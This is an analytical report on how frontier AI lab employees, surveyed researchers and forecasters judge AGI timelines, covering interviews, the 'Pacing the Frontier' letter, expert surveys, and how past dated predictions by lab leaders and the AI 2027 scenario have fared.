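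The academics also disagreed among themselves. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce a paradigm-shifting idea, but expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within one or two years. The two groups' views differed only in degree, and both groups included people who thought AI would find it harder to choose good research ideas than to carry them out. Of the 25 transcripts, 16 contained some technical doubt about explosive growth, but only two participants clearly rejected the premise that AI could recursively improve itself.

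Lab and university researchers differed more sharply in how they talked about the subject at work. All the current lab researchers said that they regularly discussed recursive improvement with colleagues, and some said that their leaders encouraged it. One added that these discussions took place "even if people in the labs are not believers in AGI". The remark is confirmation from inside a lab that sceptics work there, but it does not show how many. By contrast, one PhD student said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Colleagues' reactions may therefore affect both what each group believes and what it is willing to say, although anonymity will have reduced the effect on what people said in the interviews.

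Field and colleagues describe their sample as deliberately varied, not random. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part. They found seven through papers on AI that automates research, eight through workshops on related subjects, and ten through recommendations and contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. People who had never thought much about the subject had little chance of being chosen.

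The counts are also less reliable than they look. Field alone devised the themes, so nobody could check whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. Claude assigned participants to the categories in the charts. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for internal use. In the results, only half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly expected labs to keep such models internal. The difference may come from the wording, but it is large for such a small group.

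Seven lab researchers would be too few to support a percentage even in a random sample. Even if all seven had agreed, about a third of all lab researchers could still have disagreed, because if 65% of them held a view, a random seven would all hold it about 5% of the time. The interviews are better evidence of the range of views inside labs, and they show that a researcher can see a clear path to automated research without expecting a sudden break.

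### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, lab employees published a much larger show of opinion, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The employees wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, and The Decoder pointed out that they did not call for a pause.

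The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the public list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives the same total. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the number passed 1,200 within a day, and Willison (2026) gave it as 1,324 in early August. Chief scientists headed the list, and further down were recruiters, sales staff, a network engineer and a content producer.

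On the evening of the launch, AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of the open letter's signatories by the number of employees on LinkedIn. The blogger thezvi reports his figures in the post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signatories in akrolsmir's copy | Signatories in Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
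| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

Trask's shares are rough. LinkedIn headcounts include people who have left without updating their profiles and omit employees who don't use the site. His Google figure probably overstates the share at DeepMind, because the signatories include staff from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, but the headcount he uses, about 10,000, is far too small for Google as a whole.

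The signatories' only statement about timing is that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They attribute this belief to the companies, qualify it with "could", and don't give a date or mention AGI. Someone who expected automated research in 2040 could honestly sign, because an international system for checking what AI developers are doing might well take a decade to build. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed while writing that he did not know "whether or when" it might be necessary to slow AI down.

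Some signatories revealed more in their public comments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the work urgent because many experts think an intelligence explosion is plausible within two years. He was reporting other people's views, and a plausible event can still be unlikely. His colleague Micah Carroll expected new models every couple of weeks that would make misuse and failures more serious, and thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown "in the near future". Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big gains in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder. He was describing the current speed of progress, which he can see at work, and did not predict how far it would go. When akrolsmir copied the letter's website, only 70 people, about 6% of the signatories at that point, had left a comment.

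thezvi takes the letter as unmistakable proof that many lab employees expect automated AI research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might follow. He also praises its drafters for wording that lets people sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face". The second point undermines the first. If people with very different expectations could all sign, their signatures can't reveal which expectations they hold. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, complained about the same vagueness. He thought that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean present security failures, while the signatories might have the end of humanity in mind.

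Employees also risked less by signing than they would have in a protest against their employer. Amodei, Clark, Kaplan and Pachocki all signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. An employee who agreed only mildly had little reason not to sign, and some may have signed because their manager had.

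The views of people who did not sign are even harder to infer. If every Anthropic signatory expected AGI within five years, the share of Anthropic's staff with short timelines would be at least 9.8%, but it could be as high as 100%, because the other 90% might have missed the letter, thought it too weak, disliked petitions or believed that AGI was far away. If only half the signatories had short timelines, the minimum would fall to about 5%. The letter is strong evidence that more than a thousand people at these companies want the option of slowing AI research, but at best it sets a low minimum for the share of staff who expect AGI soon.

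### Public warnings from individual staff

After resigning from Anthropic, Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two of his former colleagues publicly backed him. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence do what people intend, and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI that is more capable than they are), wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly "in the next few years".

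A forecast of extinction depends on both the chance that sufficiently dangerous AI will exist in time and the chance that it will then kill everyone. Suppose Hubinger's figure is exactly 10%. If he thinks such an AI would have a 20% chance of killing everyone before the decade ends, he must also think it has a 50% chance of arriving in time. If he puts the danger at 80%, the chance of arrival drops to 12.5%. Someone who thinks the technology is more dangerous can therefore expect it later and still give the same odds of extinction. Marks gave no odds, and "could" is compatible with a chance of 2% or 40%.

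Marks also wrote that concern generally rises with seniority. If he is right, ordinary staff worry less than executives, and leaders' statements are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks. He did not say how he knew this, and people who are more concerned do not necessarily expect AGI sooner. Senior people may worry more because they see more unreleased results. It could equally be that the most worried people joined early, when the companies were small, and rose as they grew.

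Coxon also wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas he thought people at Anthropic understood the risks well but felt locked in a race, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's staff signed the letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, which fits his account. The gap could also arise because a larger share of OpenAI's staff sell or support products, or because the letter spread more quickly inside Anthropic, where several founders had signed.

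Hubinger and Marks both work on safety, as do many of the employees who speak publicly about extinction. In Field's earlier survey, safety researchers were the group least likely to think AGI is too distant to worry about. Their writing is good evidence of their own beliefs, but engineers who work on billing or data centres may not share them.

Axios also reported that dozens of people inside the labs had sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned" in conversations with its journalists over several months. This group is broader than a few safety researchers, but it includes only employees who were willing to talk to reporters, and their growing concern doesn't show when they expect AGI. The journalists called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

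### Who stays silent

Even on a letter that their own executives had signed, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (about 24%) withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online, and others may have worried about colleagues who disagreed or about their next employer.

Contracts have also kept people quiet. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. According to AIWI, an initiative that supports whistleblowers in AI, the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement came to light because one employee refused to sign it. The agreement barred people from ever criticising the company, under threat of losing shares they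 had already earned. It bound more than 500 former employees, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites.

Such agreements can hide scepticism as well as alarm, so private timelines aren't necessarily shorter than public ones. A former researcher who said that OpenAI was nowhere near AGI and was overselling its progress would also be criticising the company. Someone whose early date rests on the results of an unreleased model can't describe those results, so their forecast will look less well founded than it is.

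Sceptics also have a financial reason to stay quiet. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that labs need to raise "another $20 billion every year" and have to manage what investors expect. Employees who own shares benefit when investors expect a great deal, so one who thinks AGI is decades away gains little by saying so. Journalists also have little reason to interview that person, because an engineer who expects ordinary progress is not much of a story.

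xAI's staff are the hardest to assess. thezvi noted that the company was conspicuously missing from the letter, even though Musk makes some of the boldest claims of any lab leader. Its employees may disagree with him, agree with him but see no need to slow down, or have decided that signing a petition was not worth the trouble it could cause them at work.

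## How surveys and forecasters outside the labs compare

Outsiders' expectations are easier to study than those of lab staff, because researchers have surveyed thousands of people and published the questions. AI researchers at large see a 50% chance of human-level AI by sometime in the 2040s, and the median estimate from a panel of experts in several fields is 2050. People who follow the labs closely tend to say the early 2030s, a few years later than most lab leaders. Part of the spread comes from how the questions are worded, which changed the answer by almost 70 years in one survey.

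### AI researchers at large

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, asking authors at leading AI conferences the same core questions in four rounds. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That includes plumbing and surgery, so the bar is higher than in most lab leaders' definitions of AGI. AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that no major disruption held science back. The answers are therefore conditional forecasts, like those in the last column of the table for the invented forecaster Anna.

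Each respondent gave three dates with a probability for each. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. In the 2023 round, the average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 round and 2060 in the 2022 round, so it moved one year earlier over six years and then 13 years earlier in one, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. By contrast, the average date for the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier.

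For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts offered respondents $50, and 15% of the people it reached replied. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were about two-thirds as likely to take part as others. Most groups replied at similar rates, but this doesn't show whether people interested in AGI were more likely to reply.

AI Impacts published its newest survey round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports an even-odds date of 2042, five years earlier than in 2023. The respondents answered before the coding agents of 2025 and the mathematical proofs of 2026. A survey taken now would probably give an earlier date, as every round so far has, but how much earlier is unknown.

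The news site Cybernews ran a much smaller, more recent poll in the first nine days of October 2026, questioning 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. According to the Romanian technology site Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of them said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Together, these groups made up two-thirds of those polled. Cybernews set a lower bar for AGI than AI Impacts did, defining it as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person.

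The answers are also hard to reconcile. More than half the group (52.4%) said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 of the 103 gave both answers. Some of them may expect the breakthrough very soon, but others probably ticked one box without thinking about the other. With so few respondents, the poll is weak evidence that researchers' views have shifted as much as the results suggest.

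### How the wording moves the date

In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked half the respondents to name the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. It asked the other half for the chance that such a system would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. These are two ways of asking for the same forecast, so the two halves should have agreed. But people who named years put the 50% mark 17 years away, in 2040, while people who named probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

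AI Impacts asked one random group of respondents when every task would be fully automatable, and another when every occupation would be. Respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. In the 2024 round the dates were 2042 and 2098, a gap of 56 years.

The gap between the dates for tasks and for occupations is very hard to make sense of, because jobs consist of tasks. A machine that can do everything a surgeon does better and more cheaply, including diagnosing patients, operating on them and explaining the risks to their families, can do the surgeon's job, so the two dates should be about the same.

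Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that nothing disrupted science. Those asked about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more aware of obstacles to automating everything.

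The survey also included an indirect estimate. Respondents said what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and the estimate assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years people gave for tasks and far from the 93 they gave for occupations. This suggests that the task estimate is closer to what researchers believe when they reason from their own work, although an area such as image recognition could reach human level long before AI as a whole.

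Both questions set a higher bar than the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which covers only "most" valuable work, so part of the gap between the surveys and the labs comes from that difference. The surveys can't show how large that part is, because nobody asked the same researchers about the charter's definition.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, has surveyed the same experts monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists and technical staff at frontier labs. More than half are economists or policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, answer the same questions.

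In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. They then estimated the year in which this would happen if it did.

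Several parts of this definition push the date back. A system that excelled at every office job except one would not meet it, nor would a model that a lab kept for its own research. Agreement could also come years after AGI itself, because experts already argue about whether current systems qualify.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Experts therefore think AGI is more likely than not by about 2057, though 2050 is easy to misquote as that date.

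Superforecasters' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2050 have roughly doubled since the institute's earlier tournament, in which people could change their answers until October 2022. They then gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, and their 2026 answers work out at a little over 40%. Experts in the tournament gave 45.5%, close to the panel's 40% now, but at most 15 of them answered, so this is weak evidence that experts' views have stayed the same.

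The panel's forecast of AI progress on software tasks looks slow. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete tasks that take an expert 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median panelist expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours. The panel could still be right about AGI, since the definition also covers law, management and many other kinds of work that the benchmark doesn't test.

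The institute also asks how important AI will have become by 2040, on a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In spring 2026 experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Someone confident of superintelligence by 2030 would presumably give the top two levels a combined chance of more than half, while the experts gave them about a third.

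Newspapers misread one much-quoted number from the panel. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days and develops cures for cancer by itself. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance of happening. The panelists had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert who was certain of moderate progress, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everybody would call it rapid. The institute reworded its report after a reader pointed this out. Another objection was that the slow scenario already described AI close to AGI, which left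 panelists who expected less with nothing to choose. Murphy and colleagues, however, present that scenario as a plateau near current abilities.

### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

Anyone can submit a forecast on Metaculus and revise it at any time, so its dates are more current than a survey's. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 users) and October 2032 for the first general AI system (about 1,900 users). The second question requires harder tests, including having a robot assemble a model car from instructions, which helps explain why its date is about four years later.

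In April 2023, when Conjecture polled its staff, the site's median for AGI was 2031. After more than three years of rapid progress, the median is about a year later. AI Impacts' respondents moved their estimates earlier over a similar period, but they started from a date three decades further off. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, found that all five types of expert it looked at had shortened their estimates in recent years. It judged that none of the forecasts was reliable enough to rule AGI soon in or out.

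Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has a median date of December 2030 for AGI, which is close to those of lab leaders. In January 2026 he and Eli Lifland also published wide ranges for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's middle 80% ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Most lab leaders have never published a comparable range.

### People who work close to the labs

METR's staff work with some of the same unreleased systems as lab employees. Nikola Jurkovic, then an intern there, polled them and wrote on a forum that more than half had a median date for AGI before the end of 2030. When a reader asked for more detail, he said his best guess was that around 80% had "sub 2030" medians, though he may have been including dates in 2030, as his first description did. He stressed that the method "wasn't super robust", and he didn't report the number of replies or the dates people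 gave.

The poll defined AGI as AI that could automate 95% of the fully remote jobs of 2023. That leaves out nurses and electricians, and unlike the institute's definition, it doesn't require AI to beat the top tenth of professionals. A reader objected that people disagree about how hard remote jobs are, since some think many of them are nearly worthless and AI could already do them. Two METR employees with the same view of AI could therefore give different dates if they disagreed about remote jobs. The reader would rather have asked when AI would substantially speed up AI research. The answers would then have been comparable with the forecasts of Jack Clark and Jakub Pachocki.

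In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, its organisers asked attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median answer was 2033 and the mean 2034, with about half the answers between 2032 and 2037. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100 was 25%.

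People who worry mainly about AI's present harms tend not to attend meetings about extinction, and the attendees, like Conjecture's staff, chose a field that attracts people who expect AGI soon. Yet the attendees' median date for AGI is about three years later than the date by which Demis Hassabis gives it a 50% chance, and he is the most cautious of the lab leaders who name such a date. This suggests that people who believe AI is dangerous don't necessarily expect AGI as soon as lab leaders do.

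### Industry and academic respondents

If working in industry shortened people's timelines, surveys that separate industry from academia should show it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which allows the most direct comparison, the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists differed little, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. However, the panel forecast things like electricity use and mathematics scores, not AGI dates. Industry and academic respondents also gave similar answers in Field's 2025 survey.

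These results are compatible with the divide Field and colleagues found between academics and frontier lab researchers, because a few people at the labs could hold very different views without changing the industry average.

Frontier staff are probably also scarce in the AI Impacts surveys. The labs have published less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample, and Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks lab researchers are underrepresented. Even if one in ten respondents in 2023 had been a lab researcher certain of high-level machine intelligence by 2030, the average curve would have been only 55% in 2047 instead of 50%. The even-odds date would have been roughly three years earlier, still in the 2040s.

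Other selection effects may push in the opposite direction. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. A change in the mix of respondents' countries could also shift the date even if nobody changed their mind, because in 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

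### The same forecasts as yearly chances

Median dates make these groups look closer than they are, at least for anyone deciding what to do in the next few years. Converting each date into a yearly chance of AGI shows the difference.

Someone who in 2026 has a median AGI date of 2030 sees a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within four years. If the yearly chance stays constant, the probability of a year passing without AGI is the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84, so the yearly chance is about 16%.

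The expert panel gives an 80% chance that agreement comes before 2100, and its median date of 2050 assumes that it does. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%, which leaves a 60% chance of reaching 2050 without it. The 24th root of 0.6 is about 0.979, so the yearly chance over those 24 years is about 2.1%. Ignoring the 80% would have given 2.8%. Both the 80% and the 2050 date are medians across the panel, so the combined forecast may not match any single panelist's view.

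The table applies the same method to the other dates, counting calendar years from the forecast to the median.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Capability | Even-odds date | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | 29% |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | All the cognitive abilities people have | End of the decade | 16% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | 16% |
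| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | 11% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 | 9% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 | 3.8% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every task | 2047 | 2.8% |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, by agreement of the panel | 2047, if before 2100 | 2.4% |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, by agreement of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 | 2.1% |
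| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 | 0.9% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | 0.7% |

The constant rate of 2.1% a year is a simplification. The panel's own dates imply about 1.7% a year until 2039 and about 2.6% a year from then until 2050, so for the next few years the panel is even further from the labs than the table suggests. Even at 2.1% a year, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is about 8%, compared with Hassabis's estimate of 50%.

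Reaching the end of 2030 without AGI would be only modest evidence against the higher rate. That outcome has a 50% chance at the higher rate and a 92% chance at the lower one, so someone who started undecided between the two would still give the higher rate a probability of about 35%. AGI arriving by then would be much stronger evidence, and would raise that probability to about 86%. Shorter-range predictions have not yet favoured either side. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later.

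## How insiders' dated predictions have turned out

The dates for several of the lab leaders' best-known predictions have now passed, and most of those predictions were too early. Outside forecasters have also been wrong, but more often because they underestimated AI. The leaders' predictions are hard to score fairly because they often didn't say what would count as success.

### Musk on AGI in 2025 and 2026

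In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). In the same interview, he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and expected it "probably next year, within two years" (Tangermann 2024, *Smarter Than Elon*). For his prediction to come true, an AI system smarter than any living person had to exist by the end of 2025, or by April 2026 at the latest.

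Musk later treated the first date as missed. In December 2025 he told xAI staff that the company could reach AGI within a couple of years, perhaps in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). In *2025 in AI predictions*, the blogger Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, rates the 2024 forecast "mostly false" because AI's uneven abilities made a clear verdict difficult.

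The 2026 date runs out at the end of December. Taylor also quotes Musk saying in 2025 that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year, and "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure". His announcement in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived could be read as a claim that this prediction came true, but his definition covers every ability, not only mathematics. Musk had also been giving later dates. On 31 August he predicted superhuman AI that could do "anything digital" for the end of 2027, as Marcus (2026) points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. In September he said AI would beat humans in all fields by then, or by 2028 at the latest. Either he changed his mind within a few months or he was using "superintelligence" to mean something less than he had defined.

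Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026) describes his timeline as shrinking, while Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the labs, describes it as slipping. They are looking at different periods. In 2017 Musk expected AI to outperform people at everything between 2030 and 2040, and by 2022 his date for AGI was 2029, according to Fortune (2022). In 2024 his date was 2025, and since then it has moved later by about a year each year. Predicting AGI "next year" every year can be consistent if the forecast is uncertain, but not if it is "for sure". Marcus offered Musk a million-dollar bet against the 2024 prediction and another against the one from August 2026, and says Musk answered neither.

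### Altman on agents joining the workforce

In January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and that they might materially change what companies produce. He gave no threshold for judging the prediction. A reasonable test would be whether, by December 2025, agents were doing work that companies would otherwise have given to staff, and whether this visibly affected output.

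Predictions about programming came closest to being right. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of more than $500 million by September 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer added to the company's shared codebase per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it.

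Elsewhere the evidence is thin. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a demonstration in which it booked a trip, but it did not attract many users. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI coding tools of early 2025. So the prediction came true at some software companies but not for companies in general. Because Altman said "may", even a year without a single working agent would not have proved him wrong, so we can learn little about his judgement from the result.

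### Amodei on the share of code written by AI

On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that in three to six months we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He said that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it. The six-month limit for the 90% prediction was 10 September 2025.

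He didn't say whose code he meant. Taken literally, he meant everyone's, and he missed by a wide margin. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, uses the more generous reading that he meant only Anthropic's code, and still scores the prediction as false. It estimates that AI wrote around 50% of the company's merged code in October 2025, based on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees rather than measurements. A few teams had reached 90%, and the company as a whole might have been close to it if one counted scripts that were run once and thrown away.

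Fortune (2026) gives several figures for other companies, including one from a study in *Science*. The Information asked Claude to grade Amodei's prediction, and Claude gave it an "F". Claude also estimated a figure for the whole industry. That estimate is the weakest number in the table because Claude drew it from surveys.

| Code counted | Date | Share written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
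| Merged code at Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| Code at Anthropic, company-wide | January 2026 | 70–90% | Fortune |
| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% | Anthropic |
| Code at Microsoft | April 2025 | About 30% | Fortune |
| Python functions on GitHub, United States | Published January 2026 | About 29% | Fortune |
| Code that reaches production, all companies | Late 2025 | 20–25% | The Information |

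In a separate article that January, Fortune (2026) reported that AI wrote 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses, up from almost nothing three years earlier. Anthropic's figure of "more than 80%" came 14 months after the prediction and doesn't establish that the share had reached 90% even then. Some individuals had gone further, including Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code and said in January 2026 that AI wrote all of his code.

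How Amodei handled the missed prediction bothered Redwood more than the miss itself. In October 2025 he told Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff pressed him, he narrowed this to "many teams", but the headlines used his first version.

Even a correct prediction of the share of code written by AI would not have shown how much of engineers' work AI had replaced. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If an engineer wrote as much code as before and Claude wrote the other seven-eighths of the new total, Claude's share would be 87.5% even though it had replaced none of the engineer's own work.

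Redwood's way of scoring the miss is useful for other forecasts too. Redwood assumed that "three to six months" meant a median of about 4.5 months and a 65% chance within six, which leaves 35% for anything later. Someone who had given 80% to "later" would have assigned 2.3 times as much probability to what happened. Forecasters measure this advantage in bits. One bit means giving the actual outcome twice the probability a rival did, so a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 bits. Redwood thinks its own forecast would have beaten the prediction by a little over one bit, but it had not published a full forecast beforehand.

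### Quieter predictions from insiders

The best-known failed predictions are not representative. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Taylor, predicted in 2025 that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed tasks that take people about 12 hours, but only half the time. The best model METR had added by May reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take people about three hours. Schrittwieser's prediction therefore held at a 50% success rate, but not at the reliability an employer would need.

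OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. If the Riemann proof holds up, that forecast was far too cautious. In 2024, Aidan McLau, an AI developer, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of those problems, so if the proof holds, he was wrong about the year and the company, but by much less than most mathematicians would have guessed. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warned that AI capable of causing billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths in a single incident seemed likely to arrive in 2025. Taylor judges that prediction "likely false".

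The next large test is Anthropic's 2025 statement to the US government that it expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027". Amodei's hunch in February 2026 already allowed for a date about a year later. He told Patel that month that AI had advanced roughly as he expected, give or take "a year or two". With that margin, powerful AI could arrive in early 2029 and an expectation of early 2027 would still count as about right.

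### The grading of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has scored its own predictions more systematically than any lab. Its *AI 2027* is only loosely an insider forecast, because Kokotajlo had left OpenAI before he published it. In early 2026 the team compared the scenario's checkable numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and concluded that AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary estimate in July 2026 was about 75%.

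The team scored each prediction by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The team predicted that a leading lab would reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI got there in October, taking six months instead of two, or about a third of the predicted pace. Averaging such figures within categories and then across them gave 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The team preferred the category average because it thinks capabilities are a better guide to timelines than chips, which is sensible but makes the headline figure noticeably lower.

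The largest misses were about coding. The team expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for a model to fix, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. The team also decided that AI had sped up research less in early 2025 than it had believed, so its estimate of the speedup at the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

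The score for the length of coding task that AI can complete depends on which prediction is used. Progress matched a typical run of the team's forecasting model in which coding is automated in 2027. But the graph the team published in April 2025 contained an error that made the line steeper, and progress ran at 66% of the pace it showed. Readers saw only the steeper line, so the lower score seems fairer.

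The team also judged most of its descriptions of 2025 to be accurate, such as coding agents that take instructions and make substantial changes on their own. These grades deserve less weight because the team was grading its own work and many of the descriptions were vague. The scenario was clearly wrong about the race between labs. It put the leading lab three to nine months ahead, but the team now estimates the real gap at zero to two months. A reader asked how anyone could check that estimate, since the team hadn't named the leader. OpenAI also relied on its own measurements when it announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an automated research intern.

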